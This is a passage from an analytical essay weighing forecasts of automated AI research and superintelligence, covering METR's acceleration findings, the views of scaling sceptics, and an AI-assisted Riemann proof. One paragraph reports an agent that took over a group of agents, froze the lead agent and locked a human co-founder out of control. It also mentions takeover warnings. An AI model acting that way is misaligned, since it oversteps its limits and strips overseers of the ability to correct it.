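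Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI ability, then checked which better predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. But companies were already releasing reasoning models during METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't by itself explain a further doubling after October 2025.

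METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 1.9 figure is an average over a year, so if AI contributed little at the start of that year, other causes must have produced much of the early gain. Either those causes faded just as AI took over, or the pace by October was already above the average. METR's range allows for both possibilities, which have different implications for 2027.

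In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Earlier claims met the same doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who each did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author thought such a large gain was very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were real.

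Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher gets done. For example, if a researcher's output is code^*s* × other work^(1−*s*), and *s* is one third, multiplying code by eight multiplies output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. This holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and people may well write longer or less useful code when it takes almost no effort. Kwa says that METR colleagues disagree with him and that nobody else has checked the mathematics.

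The figures for employees and for the company are also more compatible than they look. In the model with computing power, when thinking and computing have equal weight, the pace of progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity, so doubling the pace takes a fourfold gain in productivity. A twelvefold gain would multiply the pace by about 3.5, which is above METR's range. Either the employees overrated their gains, which is likely, or research depends on computing power more than equal weights imply.

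According to METR, people still run the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". METR also found no convincing evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or chips for training or experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. That finding bears directly on Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, but METR changed its mind about them several times during the visit and said it might be missing some.

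### The missing evidence

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

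Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would help other companies go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

His reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a story of rapid progress can help a company do that. METR doesn't take payment from the companies it evaluates, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed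 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster after October 2025, but gives much less support to the claim that AI caused most of the rise. On the second claim, readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement of documents they can't see. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam's figures from inside the companies show that time horizons have the same weakness.

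### From an acceleration to a date

Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project used them to forecast dates. Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. An increase from 1 to 1.9 is a gain of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that gain is 0.72, so the acceleration attributable to AI is about 1.7. The same calculation with METR's figure for all developers gives 1.3.

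Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi, so 1.7 was well above his range. The AI Futures forecasters had also thought 1.7 very unlikely, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given it less than a 4% chance. The group calculated that AI was now speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

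They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | What the forecasters did | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI judges research ideas well enough | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
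| Gain per index point | Extended the rise in how much each further point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Reported productivity | Extended employees' estimates of their own gains along an exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Filtered model | Kept only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out further speedup from automation, so their estimates are conservative in that respect. The forecasters also used a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. SAR would have to come before superintelligence.

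The filtered model is the most fragile of the methods. The forecasters already had a model of AI progress with many uncertain settings, such as how good current systems are at choosing experiments. They kept the existing spread of values for these settings but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's figure. In the median remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. AI that good needs little further improvement to become a SAR, so the forecast date is very early.

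This is the right way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one in 25 simulated futures passed the filter. If the model is wrong, the futures that passed are those whose errors happen to produce the right number, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine which assumption was wrong. They also tried a second filter, which required an acceleration of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. That moved the date later because it removed futures in which the acceleration had been growing even faster.

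The methods share much of their evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's figures about itself, so their close agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If the true acceleration is 1.3, several of the dates move later together.

All the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They based this forecast on everything they considered, not on any single row of the table. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

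Their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 relies directly on Good's argument. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If TED-AI requires SAR, her forecast implies that, once SAR arrives, TED-AI has about a 70% chance (0.5/0.7) of following before the year ends. People who think experiments and training runs will limit the speed of AI research have good reason to doubt the step from SAR to TED-AI, even if they accept the forecast for SAR. Slow adoption of AI in the wider economy would not affect either step much, since both could happen inside one company.

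### How far other forecasters go

Mowshowitz moved his dates less, partly because he had already believed the companies. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5, and he was surprised that the result surprised so many people. He gives SAR a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates, as the table of doublings shows.

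Paul Christiano's warning of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months is broadly in line with the AI Futures dates, although it is about a different event. Takeover would require extremely capable AI that people have failed to control, so anyone who gives a takeover a meaningful chance by late 2027 must give extremely capable AI at least as large a chance by then, and probably a larger one. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to thezvi, Christiano also predicted very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause until work on alignment and security was in a much better state.

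In a debate, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave about 20%. Erdil has argued in earlier writing that research depends heavily on large experiments, so adding more and better AI researchers without more chips brings smaller and smaller gains. In the model that includes computing power, that means a low value of *a*.

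Erdil was the sceptic in this debate, but a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is high by most other standards. If the chance per year stayed constant from the end of 2026, the odds would be even by about 2033. That is far earlier than the 2050 date the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for AGI, though AGI is a different milestone. Erdil may not think the chance stays constant, since someone who expects a chip shortage to prevent an explosion in the 2020s may expect it to keep preventing one after that.

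METR could test part of this disagreement by repeating its assessment in 2027. If AI is mainly a very good research tool, the pace at Anthropic might stay near twice the old rate. If the feedback is as strong as Kokotajlo thinks, the pace should keep rising to three or four times the old rate and beyond, even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

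## The claim that current methods will not get there

A company can automate AI research only if its systems become good enough at research, and many scientists doubt that systems like today's ever will. In September 2026, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If one is possible, he thinks it is many technical innovations away and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

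A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Companies then train it further on conversations, code and problems with known answers. Newport's essay doesn't explain why these methods should stop working, but other sceptics give detailed reasons.

### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company building an alternative to language models. He argues that a machine must be able to predict what its actions will do before it can act sensibly, so it needs a model of how the physical world behaves. In his view, text contains little of this knowledge because writers leave out what every reader already knows. He concludes that no amount of training on text will give a system such a model.

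He supports this with a calculation. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

through the eyes alone. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Most of those bytes repeat each other, though, since one moment's view is nearly the same as the next. Children who are born blind also grow up with ordinary common sense, although they do have touch and can move around.

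In 2022, LeCun said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. This counts against his claim about what text leaves out, but less against his conclusion about current methods, because a model that can predict how an object will move may still be unable to carry it.

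He has a second argument, about errors. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each word, and never recovers, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If a model has a 1% chance of error per word, a hundred-word answer is right 37% of the time and a thousand-word answer is almost never right. The argument depends on both assumptions behind this calculation, that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them.

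### Unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who also criticised METR's time-horizon graph, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on cases that don't. More data covers some unfamiliar cases but never all of them, because new ones keep arising. He therefore expects systems of this kind to stay unreliable until developers combine them with explicit rules and symbols, as in older kinds of AI.

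In one of his early examples, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would realise that the task is to copy any number, but the network doesn't learn this rule. It has never had to produce a 1 as the last digit, so when it gets an odd number, it copies the other digits and changes the last one to 0.

Modern models are far larger and train on far more varied data, so fewer cases are new to them. It is hard to tell from outside whether they have learned more rules or just seen more examples, so a fair test needs problems that could not have been in the training data.

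### The end of growth

Even someone who thinks language models can learn almost anything might expect progress to slow, because the resources behind it can't keep growing at the same rate. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much computation (2^(1/0.05)).

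Cost also limits how long training runs can keep growing. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2026 and the cost grew 2.5-fold a year, it would cost more than $100 trillion by 2039, which is close to the world's entire yearly output. Growth in spending has to slow well before then. Training data is limited too, and Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

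The argument's weak premise is that progress still depends on these two resources as it used to. A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in skill. Companies now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which gives them new training data without more human writing. METR found no convincing evidence at Anthropic that either resource would run short enough to stop progress within a year.

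The spending limit looks solid over a longer period. Its main effect is to make a late arrival more likely, because growth would slow after the boom years. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore move probability from the middle of the century to both earlier and later years.

### Bodies and common sense

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers play draughts like an adult and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but there has been hardly any time for an aptitude for algebra to evolve. A computer's skill with words and symbols may therefore reveal little about whether it can do the other things people can do.

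AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI, published a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 researchers, including Stuart Russell, Oren Etzioni and Rodney Brooks. Its chapter on robots and other AI with bodies argues that an agent needs common sense to act in the world, and can gain it only through interaction. An agent that only watches video learns what tends to go together but can't test what causes what.

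Yet the same chapter describes a body as sufficient for learning about causes but "not strictly necessary", presumably because an agent can also run experiments in a simulated world or on a computer. It finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to robots matching or outperforming people.

Slow progress in robotics would directly delay high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labor, but a Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't need physical skills. To argue that this milestone will also be delayed, a sceptic has to show that a mind without a body can't think well enough to do research, which is a much bolder claim than that robots are clumsy.

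### What three-quarters of the AAAI respondents said

The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community. TechSpot reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and according to the chapter on robots, people who chose a topic may not be typical. According to AAAI, slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning and 31% answered those about robots. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% figure is based on the answers of roughly 150 to 260 people.

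The question asked about current methods and didn't mention a year. A researcher who expected someone to invent a better method in 2027 and build AGI with it in 2029 should have answered "very unlikely", just like a colleague who expected AGI in 2150. The answer becomes a forecast of when AGI will arrive only when combined with a belief about how long it takes to find new methods.

"Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities, so the survey result is not necessarily a dismissal of scaling. If the 76% meant a 20% chance on average and the others meant 60%, the average respondent would have given scaling about a 30% chance of producing AGI.

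It is also unclear what now counts as a current approach. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies were only starting to release reasoning models. A respondent could fairly say that the systems of late 2026 combine scaling with techniques that weren't standard when she answered. On a related question, 61.8% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the rule-based tradition that Marcus wants to revive.

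Some people who doubt scaling still worry about superintelligence. Russell, who has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, told *New Scientist* that he objected to "the vast investments in scaling", according to TechSpot.

### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

Most sceptics argue from experience with AI systems. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues instead claimed to prove mathematically that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the work required grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic computer could do it.

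They imagined an engineer with ideal conditions and as much data as she wants. The data consist of pairs, each with a situation *s* and something a person did in it. Her method must find a program *A*, no longer than a set length, that responds acceptably to new situations more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of acceptable ones in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the problem. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The method itself only has to work some of the time. A result showing that even this easy target is impossible to reach would look very strong.

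The proof links this task to a problem that computer scientists already knew to be intractable. In that problem, a solver receives example yes-or-no questions with their answers and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose the engineer had a fast method that worked on any data. The solver could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, there would be a pattern, and if it repeatedly failed, there would be none. The method would then solve the intractable problem quickly, so it can't exist.

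The crucial words are "on any data". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof applies only to a method that can learn any pattern a computer can efficiently generate examples of, including patterns made with cryptography to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is a particular kind of data with a lot of structure. A record of human chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a method that works on human behaviour but fails on cryptographic patterns.

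He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also imply that computers can't learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, though they have done so since 2012. It would even imply that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Computer scientists had seen this gap between theory and practice before. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a certain network with only three artificial neurons is intractable in the worst case. Yet engineers now train networks with billions of connections. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out, a worst-case theorem doesn't imply that every training task in practice is hard.

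The proof might be repaired if some part of human behaviour were unlearnable. People can follow arbitrary procedures, including some that scramble their input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to follow such procedures, and that learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out the steps, or a secret key, the task may be impossible but is no longer very interesting.

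Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown that human-like behaviour is tractable to learn. Even a repaired theorem would cover only learning to imitate people. An AI doesn't have to behave like a person to do research better than one, and it can learn from whether its answers are right as well as from what people did.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a direct test of Marcus's objection. It consists of small video games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored 0.5% when the games came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

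The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard software the foundation uses to compare companies. It scored 99.9% with different software, which included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory of the game.

One commenter on Newport's essay called the test completely solved and asked how Newport could think that progress needed many more innovations. Another replied that benchmarks only check knowledge. The first commenter relied on the higher score, which reflects the added software as well as the model. The second commenter's point applies to general-knowledge quizzes, but the knowledge needed to win these games isn't written down anywhere. The rise from almost zero to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that models can learn to handle at least one kind of unfamiliar problem, though small games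 are much more orderly than a workplace.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous test of this claim came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Few people had expected it so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous open questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself had said in August that it didn't expect Claude's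 methods to lead to a proof.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

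The day after the announcement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had checked four things:

- The hypothesis in the code matches the real one. Alpöge used a version from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
- The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people got the same result.
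- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the Mathlib version. Two independent tools confirmed this.
- Every step is valid, according to several checkers, two of which come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

The remaining doubt is mostly about how well people understand the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, hadn't decided in December whether to pay, and its rules require publication and two years of scrutiny. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it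 easier to read.

The length of the original proof helps in assessing LeCun's argument about errors. If each of its 17 million lines had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected mistake, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about e^−17, or one in 24 million. But Claude could use Lean to find out that a step was wrong and try again, and errors don't have to accumulate when a reliable checker can catch them.

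Marcus can take some credit here, because Lean is a strict, rule-based system of the kind he has long wanted developers to combine with neural networks. But Lean only accepts or rejects steps, and someone has to think of them. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in an easier branch of mathematics and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work with whole numbers. Claude then worked out crucial parts of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

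So a language model with a checker can contribute to original research at the highest level, at least when a mathematician chooses the direction. That is hard to reconcile with the view that such models only rearrange what they have read. How original the ideas are remains uncertain until people understand the proof. Mathematicians are still examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so people may also have been able to solve the problem on their own.

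The result provides very little evidence about tasks without a checker. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

### What still fails

Robotics remains the clearest gap. AAAI's panel wrote in March 2025 that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. That judgement is now twenty months old, but the results in mathematics since then aren't relevant to it.

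AI systems are also unreliable on long tasks without supervision, as OpenAI's success rates for its own research agents showed. Mowshowitz relays an account of a stranger failure from Sy Campos, whose company runs a group of cooperating AI agents. His co-founder asked the lead agent about an old security flaw, and the agent's content filter made it stop working. Another agent then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the co-founder out of his main way of controlling the agents, whereas an experienced employee would have asked someone what to do.

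The evidence on common sense is mixed. Mowshowitz reports that Colgate has replaced market research with questions to simulated customers, played by language models, and claims 90% accuracy. If the claim is right, text contains a good deal of knowledge about ordinary people. But predicting what people say about a product doesn't show that a model could look after a toddler for an afternoon.

Mowshowitz also thinks that AI is still remarkably bad at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper found that models produced better scenes of detective fiction when she asked them to predict how an existing book continued than when she asked them to write. Others praise the prose of Google's newest model. A proof checker can't judge a novel, so developers have no easy way to give a model feedback on which of its sentences were good.

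### What could still prove the sceptics wrong

LeCun's position is less of a reason to expect a long wait than people often assume, because he doubts the method more than the date. In October 2024 he said that getting his own approach to human-level AI to work would take years, if not a decade. Even a decade would end in 2034, well before the 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. In January 2025 he also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the existing kind as the central part of an AI system. That prediction will have been wrong if the leading systems of 2030 are still recognisably language models.

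Marcus has gone further than most critics in writing down what would count against him. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten tasks, and he loses if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours and turning ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check. Both look much closer than they did when he made the bet, although ARC-AGI-3's games are simpler than commercial ones and Claude wasn't translating other people's published proofs. The list also includes writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Marcus wins if AI fails at any three tasks, so he could win even if AI takes over most of AI research, because that work doesn't require skills such as screenwriting.

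Newport offers no date and no test. He says that many key innovations are missing but doesn't list them, so nobody can check whether they have arrived. He also points out that AI is much more than language models, and that self-driving cars and the programs that beat people at games use other methods. That weakens his case for a long wait, since one of those methods could supply what language models lack. Evidence could soon contradict his dismissal of AI that improves its successors, which he calls a trope from the 1960s. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, the process has already begun in a weak form, and he would need to explain why it will stop.

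## The claim that superintelligence is not a clear target

Some critics of the early dates doubt that superintelligence could arrive in any particular year, because they don't think intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They would hold this view even if AI were already speeding up research tenfold. The writer Kevin Kelly, in an essay that The New Atlantis praised, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept for this reason.

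Philosophers and AI researchers have reached similar conclusions by different arguments. Some of these arguments, if correct, would undermine a forecast, but a forecaster could accept others without changing any predicted dates.

### Machines that succeed without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, argued in 2023 that AI is a form of agency without intelligence. By agency he means the ability to act on the world and complete a task. People usually need intelligence for that, so when a machine writes a decent essay, we assume it is intelligent too. Floridi thinks engineers have separated agency from intelligence. A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what a plate is, partly because it is built as a closed box in which spraying hot water is enough. He thinks language models similarly succeed without understanding, in a world that people have filled with digital text and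 adapted to machines.

If Floridi is right, no machine of this kind will ever be more intelligent than a person, because it has no intelligence to compare. But his distinction doesn't limit what machines can do. A program that proved theorems, wrote software and broke into bank networks would still be unintelligent by his standard, and the break-ins would do just as much harm. Floridi has also called human-like AI logically possible but utterly implausible. That prediction doesn't follow from his distinction, so it needs separate evidence.

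### Why one score won't do

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticises how people in AI conceive of general intelligence. In a 2024 article in *Science*, she wrote that AI researchers often describe intelligence as a capacity that grows with computing power and can serve any goal, while many scientists who study people and animals see it as a set of abilities that suit a particular way of life. In an earlier paper, she warned against treating success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

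In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most detailed argument against measuring intelligence on a single scale. They imagine someone who lists every kind of mental task, gives each a weight, and combines a system's scores into one number. They say that for any such formula, another, about as plausible, would give a very different result.

A made-up case shows how easily this happens. Suppose a person scores 1 at mathematics and 1 at practical judgement, while an AI scores 10 and 0.5. Let *w* be the weight on mathematics. With an ordinary weighted average, the AI beats the person when

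10*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) > 1,

which means whenever mathematics counts for more than about 5%. If we multiply the scores instead, as 10^*w* × 0.5^(1−*w*), mathematics has to count for more than about 23%. And if we judge each by its weakest ability, the AI loses whatever the weights are. Nothing about the AI has changed between these verdicts.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University, makes the same point with animals. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, and each manages well enough in its own surroundings. An extra ability can be a handicap, since it uses energy and may bring in more information than the animal has time to sort. On this view, it is unclear in what respect a superintelligence would be superintelligent, and whether that would help with the tasks people want it for.

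### Bodies, cultures and octopuses

Chollet, the software engineer who later designed the ARC tests of unfamiliar puzzles and games, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argued that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could not have done much that we would recognise as brilliant. Chollet concluded that most of what we call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. He compared improving the brain alone to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up only the conveyor belt.

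Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. He concluded that general intelligence cannot exist.

Nine days later Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the Singularity Institute. His *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. Our world is much more orderly, and in it some methods really are more general than others.

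Yudkowsky's example is a rule for predicting coin flips that goes back to the eighteenth century. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

If a biased coin gives 73 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as 74/102, or 72.5%. If another coin gives 7 heads in 100 flips, the estimate is 8/102, or 7.8%. A rival rule that always predicts 73% does slightly better on the first coin but much worse on the second, so Laplace's rule is more general. A person is more general still, because she will notice when a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while the rule's estimate settles at one third. "More general" can therefore reasonably mean doing well across a wider range of the situations our world produces, which doesn't require a universal scale.

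Chollet's evidence about bodies and upbringing is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, not how much. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go in three days without using any human games. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AI may not learn politics or medicine as quickly. Today's language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written, so they are a poor example of a brain cut off from culture. Chollet's factory comparison has held up better because it resembles the argument that AI researchers will have to wait for chips and experiments no matter how clever they are.

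### A bad goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what happens when a whole research field aims at AGI than on whether AGI will arrive. It argues that people use the term as if they agreed on its meaning, and so never argue openly about what they want AI to be for. "General" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including coping with many tasks, being trainable for any task, handling data unlike the training data, and doing things that surprise people.

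Choosing which abilities count also involves judging what is worth having. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, its agreement with Microsoft instead defined AGI as AI systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that profit threshold by selling a fairly ordinary product to enough customers, while a system that outperformed people at most work might still lose money.

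The paper concedes that someone might define AGI better, but argues that a single grand goal would still crowd out smaller ones, and that the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. The second worry seems justified. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in an essay title that AGI "is already here". Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote, with Richards and colleagues, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which calls even defining superintelligence "a fraught exercise".

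If superintelligence is not a clear target, that is a good reason to use the word carefully, and perhaps to fund different research, but not to expect AI to improve more slowly.

### What Bostrom's definition needs

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, avoids several of these objections. It explicitly leaves open whether the system is conscious. If "smarter" means better performance, a system can meet the definition even if Floridi would call it unintelligent.

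Nor does the definition need a single scale. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be an AI's scores in different fields, and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on those of the best people. If the AI leads in every field, then

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … > *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

for any positive weights. People who disagree completely about which abilities matter would still have to agree on which of the two is ahead.

"Practically every" field allows some exceptions without saying how many, so it is unclear whether an AI that leads in nine fields and trails in the tenth qualifies. Suppose AI overtakes the best people in one of ten fields in 2027 and in another every three years after that. Someone who requires eight fields will date superintelligence to 2048, and someone who requires all ten will date it to 2054. The definition still gives an approximate date, within a range of six years. If AI did not overtake people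 in the last field until 2150, the range would be about a century.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but much of its argument is against a more extreme idea, a "maximally intelligent" machine that could solve any solvable problem. It objects that nobody knows how to build one, and that its calculations might take too long to help with climate change. This is a fair reply to people who promise that AI will discover all of physics. But a machine can fall well short of maximal intelligence and still meet Bostrom's definition by being far better than people in practically every field.

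The draft is more convincing about benefits. Climate change is hard to stop largely because billions of people and many governments would have to act against their short-term interests, and it isn't clear which superhuman ability would change that. Some enthusiasts want to burn more energy on AI now in the hope that superintelligence will repair the climate later. They are taking a known risk for an unexplained benefit, and they need to say which abilities would produce it.

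### Which premise each critic denies

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into steps so that opponents would have to say where they disagree:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
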